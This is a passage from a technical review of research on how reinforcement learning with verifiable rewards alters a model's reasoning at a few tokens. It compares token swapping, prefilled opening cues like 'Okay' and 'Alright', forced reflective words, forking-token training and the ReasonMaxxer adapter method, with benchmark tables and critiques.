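A single replacement can matter, as in one answer to a 2025 AIME problem that asks how many pairs of integers satisfy an equation. The solutions form two families, with 51 pairs in one and 67 in the other. After the sum of 118, the base model's greedy token would have started a new section, but it was replaced with the RL model's token, "Wait". The text that follows, most of it written by the base model, checks whether the families overlap, identifies (0, 0) as a shared pair, and gives the correct answer of 117. The base model had failed this problem on all 16 attempts without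 replacements, but succeeded on 10 with them.

In another answer, the same kind of replacement didn't help. The solution to a problem about a rhombus on a hyperbola had placed the diagonals along the axes without justification. "Wait" replaced "So", and a correct objection to that assumption followed. But the rest of the answer still relied on the assumption and reached a wrong result. The base model, the RL model and RL-REPLACE all failed this problem on every attempt.

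Some number replacements corrected mistakes. In a game where a player may remove one or four tokens, the base model's greedy choice was to write that a player removes two, while the RL model chose 4. A correction like this depends on what the problem says, so a general habit of pausing or checking would not produce it.

These counts come from successful answers, but they don't show which replacements made the answers successful. The mix of types was almost the same on problems the RL model solved by itself and on problems it didn't. RL-REPLACE also makes every replacement, whether a correction or a synonym, so the 4% is probably well above the share that matters. Testing one type of replacement at a time would show, for instance, whether the wording changes can be left out without losing accuracy.

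### Recovering the gain with fewer swaps

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* looks for the smallest set of swaps by comparing ways to select them. The base model proposes a token, and one of three criteria decides whether to replace it with the RL model's choice:

- the entropy is above a threshold;
- the KL divergence between the two models is above a threshold;
- $\Delta \log p$, the change in the proposed token's log-probability, is below a threshold.

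*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* adjusts the thresholds to compare the criteria at equal replacement rates. Selecting tokens by $\Delta \log p$ recovered the RL model's full performance with the fewest replacements. The paper concludes that the direction of a change is more informative than its size alone.

The "So"/"But" example suggests why. The KL divergence is 0.573 whichever token the base model proposes. If it proposes "But", a swap is pointless because the RL model also prefers "But". Selecting by divergence would still replace the token, but selecting by $\Delta \log p$ would not, because the value is +0.75 for "But" and −1.61 for "So". Entropy is even less precise because it also selects positions where training changed nothing.

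Part of the advantage may therefore come from avoiding identity swaps, which replace a token with the same token. These made up 30–50% of all swaps in cross-sampling, so leaving them out would reduce the count considerably without identifying any new important position. Counting only swaps that change the text would show how much of the advantage remains.

Selecting by $\Delta \log p$ can also shift the base model's token probabilities further than RL training did. Suppose the threshold is zero and the replacement is a fresh sample from the RL model. At the example position, the base model proposes "But" 40% of the time, and the procedure keeps it. The other 60% of the time, the procedure discards "So" or "Now" and samples from the RL model, which produces "But" with probability 0.85. The probability of "But" is then $0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.85 = 0.91$, higher than the RL model's own 0.85. The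 divergence rule would replace the token every time and produce "But" with probability 0.85. If the RL model's changes tend to help, exaggerating them at some positions could make up for omitting them at others.

*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) also concludes that a few tokens, about 8%, account for most of the gap between a base model and a stronger reasoning model. The paper reports that these tokens occur mostly very early in the answer, usually where the model chooses a method, and that the model is least sure of the next token at these positions.

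The study included two controls, which make for a more demanding test than comparing with the base model alone. One used the stronger model's tokens at random positions, and the other used them for the entire first part of the answer. Both controls did worse, even when they replaced 25% of the tokens, than replacing about 4% at positions where the models disagreed strongly. Being early in the answer is therefore not enough to make a token important.

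However, RL alone didn't produce every stronger model in this study. One experiment paired Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned by imitating answers from DeepSeek's R1. Replacing about 20% of the tokens recovered about 91% of the gap in pass@8. This larger share of tokens fits the earlier finding that imitation changes more predictions than RL does. The main experiments, which used Qwen3 models, have the same limitation unless their stronger model learned by RL alone. The Llama result shows that targeted swaps can recover most of a gap that came from imitation, not only one that came from RLVR.

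## Forcing openings and reflective words without the RL model

Token swapping needs the RL model at every step. A stricter test of the sharpening view inserts a few fixed words into the base model's answer without using the RL model. If the same words recovered the whole gain on every problem, RL would have taught the base model little more than to use those words.

The simplest version is prefilling. The experimenter writes the first tokens of the answer, and the base model continues from there with its weights unchanged. For a problem $x$, an opening $c$ and the rest of the answer $y$,

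$$p(c, y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, c)$$

Prefilling sets the first factor to 1 and doesn't change the second. Any gain in accuracy therefore comes from the choice of opening, not from a change in how the model continues after it.

### Finding an opening that helps

Wang, Dravid and colleagues noticed that half of Olmo-3-7B's correct answers on MATH-500 began with a period and a blank line, compared with 14% of its wrong answers. On the 340 problems where the model's answers included both this opening and others, answers with this opening were correct 47 percentage points more often, so easy problems attracting the opening can't be the whole explanation.

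The team then searched for good openings, which it calls cues, without using any correct answers:

1. Find the 20 openings of one or two tokens that the base model is most likely to write, averaged over 30 training problems.
2. Sample 16 answers to each problem after each opening.
3. Choose the opening after which the final answers agree most, measured by their entropy.

If 12 of the 16 answers to a problem agree and the other four share a different result, the entropy is 0.81 bits. If all 16 agree, it is zero. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, but on Olmo-3-7B the chosen cue came within 1.1 points of the best of 500 openings that the team tested.

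For Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B, the search found the same openings that RL makes more likely: the blank line followed by "Okay", and "Alright,". For Qwen3-4B, it found "To determine". For each pair of model and prompt, the team used the same cue on all problems.

In the Olmo cue, "Okay" works almost as well without the blank line (74.9% on MATH-500, against 76.9% for the full cue). But directly after the prompt, the base model gives "Okay" a probability of about 0.000013 and ranks it 542nd on average, so it would open only about two answers in a run that samples 154,000. The blank line has a probability of 0.24, and "Okay" usually follows it. RL can only reinforce tokens that it samples, and it would sample "Okay" far more often after a blank line. Promoted tokens may therefore have high base ranks partly because RL samples such tokens more often, and not only because they would help.

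### How much of the gain an opening recovers

Wang, Dravid and colleagues sampled 32 answers per problem, of up to 31,744 tokens each. The last column below applies the recovery rate from the previous section to their results.

| Base model | Problems | Base | Base with cue | RL model | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 109% |
| Olmo-3-7B | AMC 2023 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% | 81% |
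| Olmo-3-7B | OlympiadBench | 24.7% | 36.5% | 41.6% | 70% |
| Olmo-3-7B | AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 49% |
| Olmo-3-7B | AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 22.7% | 30.0% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 72.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | AMC 2023 | 46.1% | 72.1% | 71.4% | 103% |
| Qwen3-14B | OlympiadBench | 34.3% | 51.4% | 50.4% | 106% |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | 10.1% | 30.0% | 26.6% | 121% |
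| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2025 | 7.6% | 21.3% | 21.9% | 96% |

Forcing two fixed tokens in Qwen3-14B matches the RL model's performance on every set of mathematics problems. In Olmo-3-7B, it matches the RL model's performance on MATH-500 but recovers only about half of RL's gain on AIME.

The cues don't always help. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Olmo's cue raised accuracy from 50.2% to 69.8%, but Qwen3-14B's cue lowered it from 86.3% to 82.6%. None of the tested openings helped Llama-3.1-8B much. Its accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at or below 2% with one prompt, and with a prompt that included worked examples, every opening lowered it slightly.

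Longer answers don't explain the gain. Olmo's cue increased the average length from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but ten random openings also made the answers longer, and none came near the cue's accuracy. When the team cut the answers off at shorter lengths and rescored them, answers with the cue were already more accurate at 1,000 tokens.

### Starting RL from the cue

If RL mostly teaches a model to open well, training should add little once the opening is supplied. Wang, Dravid and colleagues tested this by writing the cue into every training attempt and excluding its tokens from the update. Before any training, the cue alone made Olmo-3-7B as accurate as about 100 steps of standard training did, and Qwen3-14B as accurate as about 50 steps did. Further training with the cue improved both models only a little. Qwen3-4B gained more, and after 100 steps with the cue it was as accurate as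 after 300 standard steps.

The team also let one Olmo model write the opening and the other continue, switching two tokens after the first blank line:

| Opening | Continuation | Accuracy, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 41.7% |
| Base | RL | 43.7% |
| RL | Base | 77.7% |
| RL | RL | 75.1% |

Starting with the RL model's opening raised the score by over 30 points, while having the RL model continue from a base opening raised it by two. The second comparison may understate what the RL model can do. Many base answers start with a single line break, and in those the first blank line may come late or never, which would leave the RL model little or nothing to write.

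RL isn't even necessary to make the model choose the cue by itself. The team changed one weight matrix in the last layer so that the cue's probability rose to 0.95. Let $G$ be the gradient of the cue's log-probability with respect to that matrix, $h$ the layer's input on ordinary text, and $C = \mathbb{E}[hh^\top]$. The change that raises the cue's probability most, for a given average disturbance of the layer's output on ordinary text, is to first order

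$$\Delta W \propto G\,C^{-1}$$

This edit brought the accuracy of both Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B close to its level with the prefilled cue and hardly affected how well they predicted ordinary web text.

### Why a word like "Okay" helps

The word's meaning seems to matter little. Wang, Dravid and colleagues repeated part of Olmo-3-7B's earlier training after replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data, including in the synthetic reasoning traces that usually began with "Okay". Opening with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model that had trained on the original text. (Both scores are low because the team used a tenth of the usual data for this stage.)

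An opening word could also lower the score. In another version, the team additionally put "Okay," in front of unrelated short questions. This model scored 26.7% with no cue but only 0.2% when its response opened with "Okay", because it tended to write a new question and answer that instead.

A cue therefore works when the training data has paired it with careful reasoning. This supports the sharpening view for these models, since they already had the ability before RL.

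### The "Alright" test on AIME

Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test with Qwen3-4B. Instead of searching for an opening, they used "Alright", their RL model's usual one. They compared forcing this opening alone with RL-REPLACE, which also starts every answer with "Alright". The difference between the two measures what RL-REPLACE's later replacements add.

| Condition, 120 AIME problems | pass@1 | pass@16 |
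|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 30.00% |
| "Alright" | 13.23% | 35.00% |
| "Alright, I" | 11.61% | 35.00% |
| "Alright", then the base model's greedy token at disagreements | 14.74% | 36.67% |
| RL-REPLACE | 18.44% | 43.33% |
| RL model | 19.32% | 40.00% |

Forcing the opening "Alright" recovers 35% of the gain in pass@1. The later replacements add another 5.2 points (95% interval 3.1 to 7.6), or 56% of the gain. The control with the base model's own greedy tokens adds only 1.5 points.

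The 35% figure is rough. Adding the "I" cut the recovery to 17%, even though the RL model usually continues with ", I have this problem". The base model's accuracy also varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs, so a difference of one or two percentage points may be noise.

The 5.2 points may also depend on the opening. Olmo's RL model was hardly better than its base model when it had to continue from the base model's opening. If the same holds for Qwen3-4B, the later replacements would help less without "Alright". Starting RL-REPLACE at the second token, after the base model's opening, would test this.

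### Why the two studies disagree

An opening recovers nearly all of the RL gain in one study and about a third in the other. Harder problems can explain at most part of this difference. Olmo's recovery rate falls from 109% on MATH-500 to 49% on AIME 2024, which fits that explanation, but Qwen3-14B's cue recovers the full gain on AIME too.

The strength of the RL model probably matters more. The recovery rate is a fraction of the RL gain, so the same opening has a lower recovery rate when compared with a better-trained model. Both teams trained Qwen3-4B, which allows a rough comparison. The RL version by Wang, Dravid and colleagues reached 75.4% on MATH-500 and 14.8% on AIME 2024. The version by Zhang and colleagues reached 84.4% and 23.1%, despite being limited to about a quarter as many tokens per answer. Zhang's version had learned from about three times as many sampled answers and from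 a harder set of problems.

Forcing Qwen3-4B to open its answers with "To determine" raised its MATH-500 score from 54.9% to 71.5%, which is 81% of the gain from the weaker RL version. If RL had raised the score to 84.4% instead, the same opening would have recovered 56% of the gain.

The prompt format also matters. Wang, Dravid and colleagues give the problem as plain text, while Zhang and colleagues use Qwen3's chat format with thinking mode off. In the chat format, the base model scores 71.1% on MATH-500 without a cue, almost the same as its score in plain text with a cue. The chat format may already have much of the same effect as a cue, leaving less for "Alright" to add.

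The two RL versions of Qwen3-4B also learned different openings. In plain text, training raised the probability of starting with "To" from 0.20 to 0.58. In the chat format, "Alright" most often replaced "To", but it also commonly replaced "Assistant", which continues the chat layout instead of starting a solution. "Assistant" was the base model's most likely opening in 43% of answers, so "Alright" may have helped partly by getting the model to start a solution. Forcing "To" in the chat format would separate this effect from any benefit specific to "Alright".

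An opening learned through RL can also depend on the training prompt. Olmo's RL model scores 75.0% on MATH-500 with its training prompt but only 52.8% with another one. Writing the opening into its answers raises the score with the other prompt to 77.5%.

Answer length is a less convincing explanation. The 8,192-token limit could cut off some of the long answers that "Alright" triggers, but the RL model does much better under the same limit. The RL model may have learned to finish in time, though, since the share of training attempts without a valid final answer fell from 41% to 3%.

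### Longer openings

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, gave the base model a different opening for each problem, taken from a trained model. They built this simplified RL model by keeping only the strongest single component of the change to each weight matrix and adding it to the base model, and it performed nearly as well as the full RL model. They then had the base model continue from the first $n$ tokens of the simplified model's answers. With 20 tokens, about one sentence, the base model came close to the accuracy of the full RL model.

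Cai and colleagues conclude that the gain arises mainly at the start, where the model represents the problem and settles on a strategy. But in their example, the first sentence of the answer begins "Alright, I have this geometry problem in front of me" and then restates what the problem asks for, without yet giving a strategy. Such an opening may simply work as a longer cue, much as "Okay" does for Olmo.

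The result also seems to conflict with the AIME test, where later tokens contributed more than the opening word. But 20 tokens can help more than one word, and RL-REPLACE makes many of its replacements early in the answer. Stopping RL-REPLACE after 20 tokens on the AIME problems would show how much of the 5.2 points comes from the first sentence.

### Forcing "Wait" and "Re"

The RL model also writes reflective words later in its answers. Zhang and colleagues imitated these with simple fixed rules for Qwen3-4B. One rule inserts "Wait" whenever the base model starts a section header directly after a formula. A similar rule inserts "Re", which can begin words such as "Recheck". Softer versions only add a constant to the score of "Re" and then sample as usual.

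| Rule, 120 AIME problems | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00% | 30.00% |
| Force "Wait" | 4.48% | 20.83% |
| Force "Re" | 4.32% | 10.83% |
| Force both | 2.29% | 8.33% |
| Add 2 to the score of "Re" | 8.54% | 24.17% |
| Add 4 to the score of "Re" | 8.49% | 24.17% |

Forcing the words more than halved the base model's accuracy. Adding 2 or 4 to their scores did not improve accuracy, and the small drop in pass@1 is within the variation between runs. At temperature 1, adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its odds by about 7, and adding 4 multiplies them by about 55, so a token with a probability of 0.01 would rise to 0.07 or 0.36.

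Other rules did no better. Forcing "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's top five candidates gave 6.25% accuracy. All 282 answers with six or more of these insertions were wrong, although the RL model writes "Wait" nearly that often. The insertions may not have caused every failure, since harder problems may produce longer answers with more insertions. Forcing "Wait" after an "Alright" opening gave 0.26%, or about five correct answers out of 1,920. Making first-person pronouns more likely, or using greedy decoding for the first 100 tokens, left accuracy at the base model's level.

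### The right word at the right time

The trigger for "Wait" came from patterns in the RL model's choices. In the 38 successful answers that Zhang and colleagues examined, "Wait" replaced the start of a section header 30 times. But a new header after a formula is often correct, and over all answers the RL model inserted the header symbol itself nearly 10,000 times. A rule based on layout doesn't depend on whether the formula above is wrong, so it interrupts sound reasoning as readily as mistakes.

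The timing of "Okay" matters in the same way. When Wang, Dravid and colleagues inserted it at the start of the first or second paragraph, Olmo-3-7B scored 69–71% on MATH-500, compared with 38% without it. Inserting it at the start of any paragraph from the third to the sixth lowered accuracy to 23–30%. By then the model has already started answering in a particular way, and a word that usually starts a solution doesn't fit.

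These results agree with the interpretability study *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff et al., 2025), which argues that a base model already has the computations it needs for reasoning and that training mainly teaches it when to use them. RL-REPLACE provides some support, because the base model sometimes carries out a correct check after the RL model supplies "Wait". But the RL model keeps correcting tokens during that check, so the base model doesn't complete it alone. Most replacements also just change the wording, so they are hard to describe as the start of a reasoning step.

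Zhang and colleagues propose a more direct test that would keep only the reflective replacements, at the positions the RL model chooses, and compare them with a rule that inserts the same words equally often. If only the RL model's positions helped, the placement of the words would explain the difference. If neither helped, the benefit would have to come from the other replacements.

The failure of these rules is also only weak evidence against better ones. Each reacts to a simple pattern, and Zhang and colleagues tried them on only one model. They didn't test a rule that decides by entropy, or a learned rule. For example, a small classifier could learn to predict from the base model's internal state when a step is likely to be wrong, and insert "Wait" only there.

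## Training on selected tokens only

Reinforcement learning can use rewards to learn when a word like "Wait" helps, which a fixed rule for inserting it can't do. But it gives every token in an answer the same credit or blame, even though training hardly changes most of the model's predictions. Several groups have therefore updated the model on only some tokens, or weighted tokens differently, to find out which ones it needs to learn from.

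### Keeping only the forking tokens

Wang and colleagues ran DAPO as usual but left 80% of the tokens out of the loss. In each batch, they computed the entropy $H_{i,t}$ at every position with the model in training, found the threshold $\tau$ that separates the top 20%, and maximised

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i |o_i|}\sum_i \sum_t \mathbb{1}[H_{i,t} \ge \tau]\; \min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_{i,t},\,0.8,\,1.28)\,A_i\big)$$

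The factor $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a forking token and 0 for any other, and it is the only change to DAPO's objective. The model still generates the other tokens and uses them as context, and the reward still depends on the whole answer. The "So"/"But" position, with an entropy of 0.943 nats, would normally count toward the loss, while the digits after "12 × 3 =" would be excluded.

The team trained the base versions of three Qwen3 models on DAPO's mathematics problems, with up to 20,480 tokens per answer. The scores are averages over 16 answers to each problem.

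| Base model | Problems | All tokens | Top 20% only | Difference | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 33.33% | 34.58% | +1.25 | 6,885 → 9,494 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 25.42% | 26.25% | +0.83 | 5,916 → 8,120 |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | 45.21% | 50.42% | +5.21 | 7,945 → 11,814 |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2025 | 38.13% | 42.92% | +4.79 | 7,057 → 12,060 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 55.83% | 63.54% | +7.71 | 9,644 → 12,198 |
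| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 45.63% | 56.67% | +11.04 | 9,037 → 11,842 |

On the 8B model, training on a fifth of the tokens worked about as well as training on all of them, since the difference of 1.25 points is only six correct answers out of 480. The larger models did better when trained on a fifth of the tokens. The benefit was mostly on hard problems. For the 32B model, it was only 0.52 points on MATH-500, where training on all tokens already reached 94.4%.

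Each AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of 11 points is equivalent to going from never solving three or four problems to always solving them. The table also gives only one score per setting, with no measure of variation between training runs. The gains on the 14B and 32B models are therefore less certain than their size suggests, although both models improved on both years' problems.

The forking-token models also wrote longer answers. Length can't fully explain their higher scores, because the 8B model's answers to AIME 2024 became 38% longer with almost no gain in accuracy.

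The 32B model trained on forking tokens also scored higher than the version trained on all tokens on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, although both had trained only on mathematics. Raising the length limit to 29,696 tokens lifted the forking-token version's AIME 2024 score to 68.12%. Wang and colleagues report results at this limit only for that version, so the gain isn't evidence that leaving tokens out helps.

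### Changing the share of tokens

Wang and colleagues also tried other shares. The 8B model did about equally well when trained on the highest-entropy 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens. For the 14B and 32B models, accuracy fell slightly when the share dropped from 20% to 10%, and considerably more when it rose to 100%. The 8B model did much worse than in any other setting when it trained only on the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy.

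The team thinks exploration explains this result, because rewarding a token that the model already writes with confidence makes the model even more confident, so its later attempts vary less. Consistent with this, average entropy during training was highest with the 20% share and much lower when only the low-entropy tokens counted. But entropy was lower with 10% than with 20%, even though the 10% run left out more of the confident tokens. Higher entropy also brought no clear gain on the 8B model. The team suggests that a small model can't use the extra exploration, but hasn't tested this separately.

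Leaving out 80% of the tokens removes much less than 80% of the training signal. Qwen3-8B was already almost certain of the next token at about half of all positions, so those positions contribute little to an ordinary update. It isn't surprising that a model can train without them, but it is more surprising that the larger models improved.

### Why the other predictions can still change

The experiment shows where the model needs a training signal, but not where its predictions change, because all positions share the same weights. An update that makes "But" more likely after a line of algebra changes weights that the model also uses to predict the next digit, the next bracket and the end of the answer.

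DAPO has no KL penalty, so nothing in the experiment keeps those other predictions from changing. The model trained only on forking tokens could therefore differ from its base model at many low-entropy positions, including some where the base model was confident. *Sparse but Critical* found that ordinary DAPO training overrides some of the base model's confident predictions. Comparing the two models' predictions on the same text would show whether this also happens when confident positions contribute no gradient.

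Many forking tokens receive a training signal without changing much. The top 20% of tokens by entropy includes enough useful tokens for training to work, but it may also include many useless ones.

### Llama and smaller Qwen models

The evidence from other models is weaker. Wang and colleagues tried Llama-3.1-8B, which initially solved only about 1% of the training problems and often repeated words, so they fine-tuned it on 10,000 correct answers from Qwen3-32B and used the remaining 7,398 problems for RL. Training on only the forking tokens still did better than training on all tokens, but both versions scored so low on AIME 2024 that the team calls the result less convincing.

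In *Beyond Entropy*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) used the 20% rule as a baseline for their own selection method. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on the training sets of GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH, and averaged the results over five random seeds. The scores below combine pass@1 and pass@4 on seven benchmarks.

| Model | Before RL | GRPO, all tokens | Top 20% by entropy | Feng and colleagues' top 10% |
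|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 10.07% | 14.75% | 12.32% | 16.35% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.11% | 25.05% | 24.84% | 29.23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.52% | 46.28% | 45.41% | 50.68% |

The 20% rule did worse than full training at all three sizes. On the 7B model, though, full training didn't raise the overall average either. GSM8K is more informative because full GRPO training raised the 7B model's pass@1 there from 67.7% to 84.7%. With the 20% rule, it rose only to 70.3%.

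Model size may be part of the reason, since the benefit in Wang and colleagues' experiments shrank to almost nothing at 8B. The type of problem may matter too. Before RL, the 7B model scored lower on GSM8K than on MATH-500, which is much harder, so many of its failed GSM8K responses probably gave the answer in the wrong form. A model can be confident when it makes this kind of error, and a rule that selects high-entropy tokens would then leave out the tokens that need correcting.

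### Selecting unusual predictions

Feng and colleagues argue that entropy is a poor guide because very different distributions can have the same entropy. Their method takes the next-token distributions at position $t$ in all the answers to a problem and averages them. It then scores each answer by the JS divergence between its own distribution at $t$ and that average:

$$u_{i,t} = D_{\mathrm{JS}}\Big(p_{i,t},\ \tfrac1G\sum_j p_{j,t}\Big)$$

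After a warm-up on all tokens, the loss includes only the 10% of positions with the highest scores in each answer. About half of these positions have low entropy, which conflicts with the idea that low-entropy positions contribute little to training.

These tokens may not be the branching points the paper claims they are. Two answers to the same problem soon diverge, so the 200th token of one has no particular relation to the 200th token of the other. An uncommon word that the model predicts confidently can get a high score simply because the other answers contain unrelated text at that position.

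One of the paper's own tests also makes the selection look less important. On GSM8K, the 1.5B model reached 57.45% with full training, 66.23% with training on the selected 10% of tokens, and 60.62% with training on the other 90%. Training on either subset beat training on all the tokens, so the choice of tokens can't explain the whole improvement. The method also differs from full training in dividing the loss by the number of selected tokens, which gives each of them more weight. The baseline is uncertain too, because full training reached 61.51% on the same benchmark in the paper's main results, which is slightly better than the result for the other 90%.

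### Weighting tokens by how much they have just changed

Instead of dropping tokens, *Sparse but Critical* multiplies each token's advantage by a weight:

$$w_t = 1 + s\left(\sigma(\alpha \cdot \mathrm{KL}_t) - \tfrac12\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$\mathrm{KL}_t = r - \log r - 1$ estimates how far the prediction has moved since the model sampled the current batch of answers. It uses only $r$, the sampled token's current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled. For a token whose probability has risen by 20%, $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is 0.018. The constant $s$ sets the range of the weights. A positive $\alpha$ (high-KL boost) gives more weight to predictions that are changing, and a negative $\alpha$ (low-KL boost) gives relatively more to those that are not.

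The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with each version.

| Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 33.61% | 18.75% | 75.08% | 42.48 ± 1.35 |
| Low-KL boost | 35.90% | 19.90% | 78.97% | 44.92 ± 0.05 |
| High-KL boost | 36.74% | 20.00% | 78.40% | 45.05 ± 0.79 |

The opposite weighting gained almost exactly as much as the high-KL boost, so the experiment gives no reason to give the changing tokens extra weight. *Sparse but Critical* takes the gains as support for the idea that a few targeted tokens drive the improvement, which would be reasonable if only the high-KL boost had worked.

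The formula makes the result even harder to interpret, because the two boosts adjust the same tokens in opposite directions yet produced the same gain. The KL estimate is never negative, so the low-KL boost leaves unchanged tokens at a weight of 1 and lowers the weight of changing ones, while the high-KL boost raises it. Perhaps varying the weights helps for a reason unrelated to which tokens get more weight. The three DAPO runs may also have been unlucky, since their spread is about half the size of the gain. Random weights with the same range would be a useful control. The paper presents the method as exploratory and warns that any benefit may depend on the model and training method.

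The weights are also only indirectly related to the sparse changes found in finished models, because they measure movement within one round of training rather than the total distance from the base model.

### Giving improbable tokens more weight

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* starts from the trained model instead. The tokens whose log-probability rose most ($\Delta \log p$) had low probabilities in the base model and remained relatively improbable after training. The team therefore gives improbable tokens more weight in the update, and reports consistent gains over DAPO across models and benchmarks.

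Unlike entropy, this rule depends on which token the model sampled. In the "So"/"But" example, "Now" (probability 0.10) would get more weight than "So" (0.50), although the entropy is the same. Suppose instead that the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, and samples the second. The entropy is only 0.056 nats, so a forking-token rule would leave this position out, while the probability rule would give it one of the largest weights in the answer. If the answer turned out to be correct, that rare token might be what the model needs to learn.

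The team also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers sampled with a top-p limit, which excludes the least probable tokens. Even a limit of 0.95 reduced performance substantially, and stricter limits reduced it further. This fits the claim that the model learns from improbable tokens. But a model that never writes them also tries fewer approaches, so it would learn less even if those tokens had no special role in the update. Sampling without the limit and dropping the same tokens only from the loss would separate the two effects.

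Researchers disagree on which way to adjust the token weights. Low-probability tokens already produce the largest individual updates, and in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025), Yang and colleagues warn against letting them dominate.

### ReasonMaxxer

All these methods still sample new answers throughout training. Akgül and colleagues ask whether this sampling is necessary if RL only corrects a few uncertain choices.

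They first checked how small a change to the weights could reproduce the RL model. They froze the base model, added a low-rank adapter, and trained it to imitate the RL model's next-token distributions on answers to 100 problems. Such an adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, and its rank is their shared width. A rank-32 adapter on the attention layers, with less than 0.5% of the model's parameters, matched the RL model on MATH-500 and GSM8K for all four pairs of models. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, even a rank-8 adapter on one matrix per attention layer (0.04% of the parameters) reached 48.2%, against 49.2% for the RL model and 23.3% for the base model.

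Changing a small number of parameters can thus produce the improvement, but that doesn't make it simple or sparse. The edit that made Olmo begin with "Okay" changed only one matrix but altered whole answers. Training the same adapter to imitate an SFT model would show whether RL's changes are unusually easy to compress.

Their training method, ReasonMaxxer, uses an adapter of the same size. It works as follows:

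1. Sample 20 answers to each of 150 mathematics problems from the base model.
2. Keep 50 problems that the model solved in some attempts but not all, which leaves 1,000 answers.
3. Compute each answer's advantage within its group, as in GRPO, and limit it to between −2.5 and 2.5.
4. Mark the positions where the base model's entropy exceeds a threshold, usually the top few percent.
5. Train the adapter for one pass over the answers.

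The loss has two parts. At the marked positions $\mathcal{D}$, it raises the probability of tokens from correct answers and lowers that of tokens from wrong ones. Everywhere else, it penalises any departure from the base model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \in \mathcal{D}} A_i \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;+\; 0.2 \sum_{t \notin \mathcal{D}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_\theta\big)$$

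(In practice, each sum is an average over its positions.) The forking-token experiment lacks the second part, the KL anchor, which penalizes changes at the unmarked positions. A gain in accuracy under this loss is therefore better evidence that changes at uncertain positions are enough to improve accuracy. Changes at the unmarked positions can still occur, and measuring the remaining divergence there would show how well the anchor works.

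### Where ReasonMaxxer wins and loses

The comparison uses published RL models, mainly SimpleRL and Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ), which trained with PPO. These are the scores on MATH-500:

| Base model | Base | SimpleRL | ORZ | ReasonMaxxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.8% | 49.6% | 43.6% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.6% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.4% | 70.6% | – | 67.4% |
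| Qwen2.5-32B | 54.8% | 64.2% | 64.6% | 63.6% |

On the 1.5B model, ReasonMaxxer beats SimpleRL by three problems out of 500, with one answer per problem, but SimpleRL has a slightly higher average over six benchmarks, at 28.7% against 28.2%. On the 7B model, ReasonMaxxer beats SimpleRL on all six benchmarks but loses to ORZ on five. The paper's claim that ReasonMaxxer performs on par with or better than RL in every case is therefore too strong. Still, the results are close, and ReasonMaxxer costs far less to train. Training the 7B model took about \$5 of computing, against an estimated \$600 for SimpleRL and \$6,300 for ORZ.

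The entropy threshold matters little within a wide range. On the 1.5B model, MATH-500 accuracy was highest with 5.2% of tokens marked, with a second peak at 2.6%. But these tests only compare entropy thresholds. Training on the same number of randomly chosen positions, or on every position, would show whether choosing uncertain positions helps.

Learning from wrong answers helps. Training the 1.5B model on correct answers only raised its score to 39.8%, about half of the full gain. This method is close to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, which the studies comparing RL with imitation of another model did not test. The result suggests that, at least for this model, about half of the gain comes from reinforcing correct answers and the rest from learning to avoid wrong ones.

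### Low scores among the RL models

Some of the baselines score surprisingly low. Akgül and colleagues report 6.7% on AIME 2024 for SimpleRL's 32B version, whereas *Sparse but Critical* reports 25.5%. For the base model, Akgül and colleagues report 1.7% and *Sparse but Critical* reports 8.2%. On MATH-500, every 32B model in Akgül and colleagues' table scores below its 7B counterpart. General-Reasoner, an RL version of Qwen3-4B, scores 74.6% on MATH-500 but only 5.0% on AMC 2023, where its base model scores 21.6%.

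The paper gives its prompts but not the temperature or length limit behind these scores. A short limit could produce such results by cutting off long answers, and so could a prompt that suits some models badly. All models in a family get the same test prompt, but ReasonMaxxer also trains with that prompt, while the RL models trained with their own. Olmo's RL model lost 22 points on MATH-500 when the prompt changed. Some of ReasonMaxxer's success may come from learning to answer in the expected form, and the scores may understate the RL models' ability. Testing each RL model with its own training prompt and a generous length limit would give a more reliable comparison.

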